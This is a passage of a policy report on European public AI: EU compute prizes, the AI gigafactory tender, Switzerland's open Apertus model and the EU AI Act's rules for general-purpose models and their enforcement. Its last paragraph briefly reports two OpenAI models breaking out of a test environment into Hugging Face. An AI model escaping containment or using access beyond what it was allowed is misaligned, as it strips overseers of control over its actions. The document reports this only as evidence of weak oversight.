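The EU has also awarded time on its supercomputers as a prize. Its Large AI Grand Challenge drew 94 proposals, and in June 2024 the Commission named four winners: Lingua Custodia, Multiverse Computing, Textgain and Tilde. They shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours. Two million hours per winner is twice the largest British award, though on older chips, and about a ninth of what Sarvam received.

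Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used its computing hours to train TildeOpen, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. Training it on about 2 trillion tokens took roughly 3.6 × 10²³ operations, half as many as Sarvam's larger model needed. The model is a reasonable result for a small prize, and it competes on values by serving languages such as Latvian, which American developers have little reason to prioritize.

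In 2026 the Commission followed this with a Frontier AI Grand Challenge to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, has a staged contest, Next Frontier AI, with €125 million for teams that want to found frontier labs in Europe. SPRIND's budget is far too small to fund the usual approaches, so, like Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, it is backing unusual ideas.

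### The gigafactories

A gigafactory would be a much larger data centre, and a private consortium would build and run it. The Commission announced the idea in February 2025 and at first wanted three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, according to BeBeez. An informal call then drew 77 proposals, as ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports. The formal tender opened on 30 July 2026 and provides for up to seven sites of two sizes. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets these terms for each site:

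| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity, first phase | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 H100 equivalents |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 H100 equivalents |
| Expected minimum power after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

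Three of the seven sites must have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a chip from 2022, and the other four can be smaller. A B200 does roughly twice as much work, so fewer than 50,000 of them would meet the requirement for a large site. News reports that describe 100,000 cutting-edge chips at every site therefore overstate what is required. Having more, smaller sites probably made it easier for governments to agree, but training a frontier model is easier with the chips in one place.

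The consortium must finance construction and pay the running costs. Once the site opens, the EU and participating countries buy computing time for five years. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the countries must at least match them, so together they would normally cover about a third of that cost. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood thinks this looks more like a subsidy for private enterprise than the AI Factories did. That is fair, although the public gets computing time for its money and pays nothing if the site never opens.

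The public money doesn't buy very much computing time. The first phase of a large site comes with at least €400 million of it. At the price of Sarvam's H100s, this would buy about 280 million GPU-hours over five years, or four-fifths of what Grok 4's training took. The authorities want managed services rather than bare machines, which should cost more, and they have to divide the hours among all their users. The operator must try to provide a single large block of time for training a foundation model on request, but only "on a best-efforts basis".

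Expert evaluators score the bids on technical quality, effect on the European AI industry, financial strength, size, services and price. EuroHPC JU then offers contracts to the highest-ranked consortia until the budget runs out. This is close to the lightest form of open tender, since officials publish the criteria and the winners keep their own customers and set their own prices.

### Compared with private clusters

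Once expanded, the seven sites would together need at least 930 megawatts. A typical AI data centre of the kind American developers now build uses one gigawatt. The seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100 equivalents, about a quarter more than Microsoft reportedly bought in 2024. The American developer xAI had 100,000 H100s running at a single site in Memphis in 2024. A large gigafactory would reach that size in about 2029, if the EU signs contracts in 2027 and finds the money for the expansion in 2028.

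Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, a site of 100,000 H100s would need about five months to train a model like Grok 4. A frontier model of late 2026, which needs about ten times as much computing, would take four years. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, two more years of progress would cut the four years to about two weeks. A gigafactory could therefore let a European developer stay a few years behind the leaders at a bearable cost, which has some value, but it couldn't help one catch up with them.

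### €200 billion and €1 billion

The gigafactories are part of InvestAI, which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in February 2025 as an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. That figure includes about €150 billion that companies and investors had already promised. Of the remaining €50 billion, €20 billion was for gigafactories.

By late 2026 the EU had committed €1 billion to them, 0.5 per cent of the InvestAI figure. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and still needs the member countries' agreement. The countries' matching funds bring the public total to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. The EU's share is 17 per cent of equipment spending, so it reaches €5 billion only if the consortia spend nearly €30 billion on equipment. If they build less, the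 public contribution shrinks too.

The EU and its members have put up less than €5 billion, even counting the first €1 billion of matching funds and the €2.6 billion for the AI Factories. The €200 billion, like France's €109 billion, is mostly money that private companies might invest.

### A slow start

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline means little, since companies rarely submit tenders early. Unfinished government budget procedures were a bigger problem. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for the medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, so that countries could complete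 those procedures and confirm their contributions. It also told bidders to recreate any tender they had already entered in the system.

Eighteen member countries have signed the purchasing agreement, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not the Netherlands. Consortia are still forming. Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy-storage maker Skeleton announced a Nordic-Baltic bid in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

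Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, but that now looks impossible for the medium sites. Winning sites have up to 18 months after selection to open, so the first are unlikely to run before the second half of 2028, more than three years after the announcement.

### Where support becomes preference

In June 2026 the Commission presented a technology sovereignty package that includes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The wider aim is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) quotes a Commission report from the same month that lists the EU's five largest cloud providers, all American. The report predicts that European businesses and public authorities will continue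 to rely on US providers "to the detriment of European service providers".

The extra data-centre capacity is light support, like France's offer of land and electricity. A sovereignty policy most easily turns into market preference through public purchasing. Any supplier can try to meet a requirement to keep data and models out of foreign governments' reach, but a requirement to be European excludes some companies however well they perform and gives European ones less reason to improve. The Commission had already moved somewhat in this direction in October 2025, with a €180 million tender for its own cloud services that scored bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty.

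The gigafactory tender contains both kinds of rule. Operations and data must be under EU jurisdiction, which is a security requirement. EU citizens or EU-controlled entities must also control the lead member of each consortium, and bidders should plan to run European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening. These last two rules are preferences, and the software plan would affect private customers as well as public ones. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, the European AI Forum pressed for sovereignty in the selection. Its members would benefit from such rules.

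These preferences are still mild. Foreign firms can join a consortium or supply it, European chips are optional, and no European developer has to use a gigafactory. A law requiring public bodies to buy European AI would be a much heavier intervention.

### Customers, chips and electricity

The most serious doubt about the gigafactories is whether anyone will use them. Public authorities cover about a third of the equipment cost, and the consortium has to sell the rest of the capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the customers most able to fill these sites include the American technology companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The tender lets these companies rent capacity as "anchor customers" and exempts the services they sell from its general sovereignty conditions. A European gigafactory could therefore mainly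 serve an American company such as Microsoft in its first years.

The Commission argues that large customers will make the sites viable at the start and that European demand will grow. Bidders have to show letters of intent or contracts from customers, and a plan with dates for reaching more European ones. India's idle GPUs suggest that cheap computing doesn't create its own demand. But the European scheme protects taxpayers better than India's new tender, because the consortium's investors lose their money if customers don't come, and governments owe only for the computing time they agreed to buy. The risk to investors may also explain why companies are slow to bid.

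Nearly all the chips will be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure supplies, and it encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase if they are good enough. Buying from three American companies does not reduce exposure to American export controls. The tender asks for sites that are immune from interference under foreign laws, but according to EuroHPC JU's preliminary slides from June, operators must guarantee compliance with any US restrictions on how they use American chips. It is hard to see how a site could do both. Chips already installed would keep working after a cut-off, unlike a rented model.

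Europe's high electricity prices are a disadvantage for gigafactories, but not a decisive one. McNeil reports that power in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. Suppose it costs €125 per megawatt-hour in Europe and €50 in America. A 150-megawatt site running all year would then pay about €100 million more in Europe. The Commission expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, or around €900 million a year spread over five years, so expensive power would add roughly a tenth to the yearly cost. Getting a grid connection quickly may matter more.

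### An Airbus for AI

Developers share the gigafactories' machines, but each still trains its own model. Tan and colleagues propose that countries share a developer too. Their "Public AI Company" would combine the efforts of middle powers such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, much as Airbus combined European aircraft makers that were too small to compete with Boeing.

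Each country would contribute an organisation, either a private company like Mistral or Cohere, or a public lab like the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The joint company would train the base models, pool computing and experts, and sell access under one brand. The national organisations would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines operate planes they didn't design. Governments could buy shares, promise orders in advance, or provide data and computing.

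The main argument for the plan is that national efforts duplicate each other and remain too small. Tan and colleagues also argue that countries lose the companies they subsidise when foreigners buy them. They cite Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used a public European supercomputer before it was bought by the American chipmaker AMD in 2024. A company with several governments behind it would be much harder to buy. The proposal sensibly starts cautiously, with four labs instead of twenty and existing open models as the first product instead of a $2 billion training run.

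Pooling would help less than the comparison with Airbus implies. Public money for South Korea's frontier project, Japan's five-year plan, Canada's commitments to Cohere, Britain's Sovereign AI Fund and the first phase of the gigafactories totals about $14 billion. Anthropic would spend that on compute in a little over four months at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Private investors would have to provide most of the joint company's money, and they would want to know who would control the company.

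Airbus's member countries each got a share of the work, with Britain making wings and Germany making fuselages. A training run is harder to divide, and every government would want the best research jobs. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that politicians would take a close interest in the proposed company's decisions, but they want its managers to follow customers' needs instead. Governments seldom give that much freedom to a company they have paid for.

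It also has less time than Airbus had. Airbus's first airliner entered service in 1974, and 2003 was the first year the company delivered more planes than Boeing. Airbus could take that long because an airliner sells for decades, whereas a model is out of date within a year or two. Airbus's customers also had few other suppliers to choose from, while a company that wants an alternative to American AI can already download a Chinese model.

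Owning a frontier developer would make the Airbus plan a heavier intervention, and EU governments would have to invest on market terms or get the European Commission's approval. Subsidies for Airbus itself led to a trade dispute with the United States that lasted from 2004 until a truce in 2021. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend pooling regional capability, but only alongside their cheaper hedge and negotiated access to foreign models. Countries could start with the cheaper parts of the Airbus plan, such as a shared service that runs open models for their governments, without first agreeing on who should own a frontier developer.

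## Switzerland's public model built on openness and legal compliance

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built a national language model called Apertus, Latin for "open", and released it for free in September 2025. Because these public institutions built the model themselves, Switzerland didn't have to decide which company should get time on its public supercomputer to train one.

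Apertus is the clearest attempt so far to compete on values. Imanol Schlag, one of its three leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). He wants to offer transparent AI that organisations can build on with confidence. In EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, Martin Jaggi, another of the leaders, calls it a blueprint for developing a trustworthy and sovereign model.

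### What it took to build

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each. Training the larger one took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times as many as SK Telecom's A.X K1 and nearly ten times as many as Sarvam's larger model, but only 1.3 per cent as many as Grok 4.

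The training ran on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, about twice as many as Britain's Isambard-AI. The 70-billion-parameter model used up to 4,096 of them at a time. Its main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, and the team estimates that repeating it would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. The repeat would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as a one-gigawatt data centre uses in five hours.

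CSCS provided the computing as a research grant. At the very low price of Sarvam's GPUs, the larger model's training run would have cost $10 million to $15 million, not counting experiments, salaries or the smaller model. Canada agreed in October 2026 to invest C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) in Cohere, roughly 75 to 115 times that amount.

### Publishing more than the weights

Most developers of open-weight models, including Meta and Alibaba, don't publish their training data. The Apertus team released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, together with the training code, intermediate versions of the models and the scripts that rebuild the dataset. Outsiders can therefore check what the model was trained on, or repeat the training with different data.

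Publishing all this doesn't in itself make a model worse, but it limits the training data. The team used only openly available data, so it couldn't buy a publisher's archive or use private data. This restriction may well reduce the model's performance more than any of the choices below, but the effect is hard to measure because developers who use purchased or private data seldom disclose it.

Full openness also makes safety training easy to remove, since anyone can train the model further. The team therefore did some of the safety work earlier, by filtering the training data. In nine languages, it deleted the 5 per cent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. Ibrahim (2025) reports in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus still reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

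The team also published a charter of eleven articles setting out the principles behind the model's behaviour, and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about them. On average, 97 per cent of those who expressed a view agreed with each article. But the articles cover principles such as preventing harm and communicating respectfully, which people in most countries would presumably support. The team used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to score the Swiss model's answers to controversial questions against the charter.

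### Respecting refusals after the fact

A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated crawlers that may not copy the site. Many owners added AI crawlers to the list only after developers had copied their pages. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they collect a page, so a later refusal doesn't affect copies they already have.

The Apertus team applied refusals retroactively:

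1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large public datasets, and took the top million English sites and the top million others.
2. It downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file blocked any one of a list of AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the team deleted everything from that site, going back to 2013.

This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the others. The real loss is probably somewhat larger, because the sites that refuse are likely to include many professional publishers, whose text is better than average.

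The method misses smaller sites, refusals after January 2025, and copies of an article on other sites. It also treats the lack of a robots.txt file as consent and keeps the site in the data, which would not satisfy publishers who think developers should ask first.

The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, has become more careful about how it describes the model. In June 2026 it advertised Apertus on its website as "Compliant at Scale" and built to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. By November it had changed this to "Responsible at Scale" and no longer mentioned the act there.

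### Making the model forget exact wording

A language model can reproduce long passages of its training data word for word, which is a problem if those passages are copyrighted or contain personal details. Apertus uses a training method called Goldfish loss to prevent this.

In ordinary training, the model predicts every token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of this adjustment:

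loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ *G*ᵢ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to the correct token *x*ᵢ, *G*ᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 otherwise, and *n* is the number of tokens not skipped. Apertus skips 2 per cent of tokens, or about ten in a passage of 500. The model still receives them as input but is never trained to predict them in that passage. When the model starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess those tokens, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest of its output differ from the original.

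This works only if the same tokens are skipped every time a passage appears, so a formula decides whether to skip each token based on the 50 tokens before it.

To test the method, the team planted passages from old books in the training data between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the finished model the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. Even for passages that had appeared 128 times, the average overlap was about 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. This was the same as for books the model had never seen. The method meant giving up only about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, and it did not noticeably reduce performance in the team's tests.

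However, 22 of the 10,672 test passages scored 0.7 or more, meaning the model reproduced much of their wording. All of them came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these with slightly different line breaks, and a difference of one token changes which tokens the formula skips, so the model can learn from one copy what was skipped in another. These texts are free of copyright, but the same weakness could affect popular song lyrics or a news agency report reprinted by hundreds of papers, whose owners are among those who care most about protection.

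### Room for other languages

About 40 per cent of the training data is in languages other than English. The data covers 1,811 languages, most with very little text. The later training that teaches the model to follow instructions covers 149 languages.

The benefit is clearest for Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four official languages. At release, Apertus translated between German and all six written varieties of Romansh better than Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Apertus has since improved, partly thanks to a translation system from the main Romansh language organisation, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article in the trade magazine persönlich.

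The performance Apertus loses by training on many languages is harder to isolate, because nobody has trained an English-only version for comparison. The nearest substitute is OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. It concentrates on English and has 32 billion parameters, less than half as many as the larger Apertus model. OLMo 2 did better than Apertus on English knowledge and mathematics, but worse on regional knowledge in other languages.

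### Results at release

The table shows the Swiss team's own tests of the versions that follow instructions. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in English (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in 15 languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
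| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Mathematics (Hendrycks Math) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |

Apertus was among the best fully open models, especially outside English, but it was well behind open-weight models of similar size released the year before. The most awkward result is in the Swiss row, where an American and a Chinese model both outscored Apertus on a test its own team wrote, partly in Romansh.

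The project's values explain only part of the gap. Meta also trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the two projects used similar amounts of computing. Losing 8 per cent of the English text and skipping 2 per cent of the tokens can hardly account for an 18-point difference in general knowledge. The extra languages and the lack of private data probably account for more.

Inexperience seems to have mattered as well. The 70-billion-parameter model improved on the small one less than is usual, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set its learning rate, which controls how far each step of training changes the weights, too low. They had no time to test other values at full scale. They also hadn't yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is known to help with mathematics and code and was used to train most of the rival models.

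This is encouraging for anyone who wants lawful training data, because a more experienced developer could probably adopt the opt-out rule and Goldfish loss without falling far behind. The team's frankness is also useful. The team reports, for example, that a less precise number format made training 26 per cent faster, but that the model suddenly got worse after about 300 billion tokens and they had to go back. A company would normally keep that to itself, and the next public project would have to rediscover it.

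### Apertus 1.5

The three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team continued training the original models, using 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. The models can now process images and audio and read four times as much text at once. They can also reason before answering, which raises the small model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. The team used reinforcement learning, which it had not done for the original models.

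Apertus 1.5 outperforms its predecessor in nearly every test, and the small version follows instructions better than all the models the team compared it with. But Xu, Turki and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones. The large model's extra training used only about an eighth as much computing as the original run, while the computing used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 40 times as many parameters. The South Korean ministry also ranks Apertus below Motif 3.

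Apertus 70B is also inefficient to run for what it can do. It uses all 70 billion parameters for every token, whereas A.X K1 uses about 33 billion and Sarvam's larger model about 10 billion. The team considered a mixture-of-experts design for the first version but didn't think the design was ready in time.

Apertus 1.5 reads images using a trained component from Emu3.5, a model by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. South Korea disqualified Naver for something similar. Using the component doesn't threaten supply, but it means that even the most open national model isn't entirely domestic.

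Adding images also created a risk for other scientists who use Alps, which is another difficulty of developing AI on a machine built for science. Collecting images from across the web looks like crawling, and websites could have blocked the network address that the whole supercomputer shares.

### The translator in Ticino

The best-documented user is Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton whose officials constantly translate documents, many of them confidential. They can use online services such as DeepL only after removing sensitive details by hand. A local company, Artificialy, fine-tuned the small Apertus model for translation, and the canton runs it in its own data centre. About 100 employees were to test it first, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*.

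Artificialy compared several models on its own translation benchmark:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 90% |
| Llama Scout (Meta) | 91.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 92% |
| Apertus 8B, fine-tuned | 94% |

The result shows that a small, cheap model can be good enough for a specific job. It doesn't show that Apertus was the best model to start from, because Apertus was fine-tuned and Llama Scout wasn't. Fine-tuning closed 40 per cent of the gap between the small model's score and a perfect one. If it had done the same for Llama Scout, Scout would have scored about 94.8 per cent. But Scout is much larger and would have needed more expensive hardware, and a difference of less than a point might not have justified the extra cost.

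Rudi Belotti, who is responsible for the canton's systems and user support, explained the choice of Apertus by saying that a public administration should use ethical software and that he valued the full publication of its training data. Confidentiality can't explain the switch, because Artificialy's earlier translation tool used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral that can also run on private machines. Belotti's reasons are evidence that a customer cares about how a developer made a model. But Luca Gambardella, who runs Artificialy, called the good benchmark results a prerequisite, so the canton's values decided between models that were about equally good.

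### Other users

The Basel news site Bajour runs Apertus on local hardware to prepare political news and search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Its editor Samuel Hufschmid cites the model's transparency as one reason for using it. Researchers at EPFL have used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for medical AI.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. Downloads are poor evidence of use, because one company's servers can download the same model hundreds of times, and a download by a student who deletes the model after an hour counts as much as one by a hospital.

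It took the developers a year to get direct feedback from real-world use, whereas a private developer would have had complaints from paying customers within days. The feedback came in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo (Anchisi, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, 2026). CSCS now also runs the model for Swiss academics. Public AI offers it to the general public and expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years" (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026).

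### Does anyone want a lawful model?

The argument for public funding is based on a market failure, in which private developers have good reasons not to build such a model even if society would benefit from it. A developer who respects a newspaper's refusal of AI crawlers loses data and earns nothing in return, because the newspaper isn't its customer. Publishing the training data helps competitors and shows copyright owners whom to sue.

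But most of that benefit depends on people using the model. Leaving a newspaper's articles out of Apertus's training data does little for the newspaper if its readers still ask ChatGPT about the news. Research is the main exception, because people studying how models memorise text need to see the training data whether or not the model is popular. Even there, OLMo, which Switzerland doesn't fund, meets some of the need.

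Sceptics reply that users choose the most capable model they can afford, and can fine-tune it if it lacks something. This is persuasive for most of what people want from a national model. Any open-weight model can keep documents confidential or keep working if its provider cuts off access. Local knowledge isn't a safe advantage either, as the Swiss test showed. The team has also published its Romansh training data, so anyone can use it to improve a stronger foreign model. That would help Romansh speakers but give them less reason to choose Apertus.

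Fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model can't make its training history lawful, because further training doesn't change what the original developer copied. The dispute is therefore about how many customers care whether a model was trained lawfully, and how much quality they would give up for one that was.

Ticino gave up very little, so we can't answer the second part from its example. A better test would offer customers Apertus and a stronger open-weight model with the same hosting and privacy at a similar price, tell them how each was made, and see which they were still using after six months. One service already offers something similar. According to *apertus model*, a page by a company unconnected to the project, customers can buy Apertus 1.5 70B for €0.70 per million input tokens and €2.80 per million output tokens through the same service as Qwen and DeepSeek, and can switch between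 them by changing the model name. The share of paid tokens that goes to Apertus there would be better evidence than download counts.

It would also help to know which models former users switch to. If they switch to a better version of OLMo, which is also fully open, they wanted openness, and Switzerland could get that more cheaply by contributing to somebody else's model. If they switch to Qwen, they mostly wanted capability. Only users who stay when a better fully open model is available want the model because it is Swiss.

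The evidence so far suggests a small demand from public bodies, newsrooms and researchers, who will choose the more transparent model if it does the job about as well. The main training run cost $10 million to $15 million, so Apertus doesn't need a mass market to be worth building. The next time a Swiss canton wants a machine translator, it could measure this demand cheaply by fine-tuning Apertus and its strongest open-weight rival on the same texts, then deciding how much translation quality it would give up for a legally compliant model.

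## Whether the EU's AI rules help European developers compete

Switzerland chose to respect websites' refusals and to publish how it trained its model. The European Union's AI Act requires weaker versions of both from anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. The European Commission's introductory page, *AI Act*, says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

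Leadership could mean that foreign companies and governments adopt European rules, or that European developers win more customers. The rules can spread abroad without bringing European developers more customers.

### Three ways that rules could help

The Brussels effect is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. Foreign companies want to keep selling in a large, rich market, and often find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how these rules can then become law in another country. A Guatemalan exporter first follows the EU's AI rules to keep its European customers (the de facto effect), then lobbies its own government to impose the same rules on local competitors. The de jure effect occurs if the government agrees.

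The de facto effect needs a market worth the cost of complying, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions for different markets. Suppose an American developer earns €2 billion a year in the EU, and training a separate model for other markets would cost €1 billion. If respecting copyright holders' refusals to let their work be used for training makes its model slightly worse and costs it €50 million in sales elsewhere, it will still train one model for everyone. A notice telling users they are talking to a machine is different, because the developer can show it only in the EU at almost no cost. Rules about training should therefore spread more easily than rules about what users see.

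The Porter hypothesis, which Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995, holds that well-designed regulation prompts innovations that offset some or all of its cost. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, distinguish a weak version, in which rules lead firms to innovate, from a strong version, in which they also become more competitive. The weak version has some empirical support, but economists still dispute the strong one. Both versions require rules stable enough to justify investment. For European developers to gain an advantage, foreign firms must also fail to make the same innovations, which is unlikely because the law also applies to them and they have more engineers.

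A trust premium is the extra that buyers pay for a product with some assurance of quality or legality. A hospital can't inspect a model's training data, so it might pay more for a model with a certificate it trusts. But a certificate helps its holder only if some competitors lack it. If every developer has to comply before selling in the EU, a European developer could earn a premium only by doing more than the law requires, or by selling outside the EU against rivals that don't comply.

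| Foreign developers' response | Do EU rules spread? | Effect on European developers |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules everywhere | Yes | Rivals bear the same rules in every market, so no edge |
| Follow them only in the EU | No | Same rules at home, possibly a disadvantage abroad |
| Keep their models out of the EU | No | Less competition at home, but European users lose the foreign models |

European developers gain the most when foreign companies keep their models out of the EU, but in that case the rules haven't spread beyond Europe. The rules would then unintentionally protect the European market, which is a heavier intervention than most of the subsidies in other countries.

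### What the Act requires of models

The AI Act is best known for its rules on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the law's current wording. Since 2 August 2025, developers of new models have had to:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
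- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including publishers' refusals;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. The Act's preamble says that no developer should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards, wherever it trained its model. Its drafters were therefore aiming to put European and foreign developers on equal terms rather than to give European developers an advantage.

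If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk.

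| Model | Training operations | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's larger model | 7 × 10²³ | 0.07 |
| A.X K1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 |
| Apertus 70B, first version | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 |
| Frontier model of late 2026 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁷ | 500 |

Most of the publicly supported models in other countries would avoid the heavier duties. But the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is now below the computing power used to train frontier models. Reaching it takes about 7 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which would cost about $12 million at the price of Sarvam's GPUs. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, which would reach the threshold in a little over three months, so Mistral is probably near or over it.

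A fixed threshold gives a European developer the same duties as an American leader with hundreds of times as much computing power. If complying cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2.5 per cent of Mistral's $400 million annualised revenue in February 2026, but only about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's current spending on compute. This is a reason to raise the threshold as frontier training grows, although a model doesn't become safer when other developers build larger ones.

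### The code of practice

The Act leaves many details open, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission published it in July 2025. Developers who sign the code can show that they comply with the law by following it. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this will bring them less paperwork and "more legal certainty and trust".

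Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21. It includes Mistral, Aleph Alpha and several smaller European firms, but also Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and has to show in other ways that it meets its remaining obligations. Euronews reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. None of the major Chinese developers is on the list. The law still binds companies that didn't sign.

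This list makes it harder for European developers to earn a trust premium by advertising their signatures, because OpenAI and Google have signed too. Codes of practice also have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. To get that presumption, under which regulators start by assuming that it complies, a developer must follow an official technical standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

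### Enforcement

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so the maximum fine is a larger share of a small developer's turnover.

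Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then and thinks it now expects developers to be ready.

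The EU unit that evaluates AI models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Weak oversight matters commercially as well as for safety, because buyers have little reason to pay for compliance if they doubt that anyone checks it.

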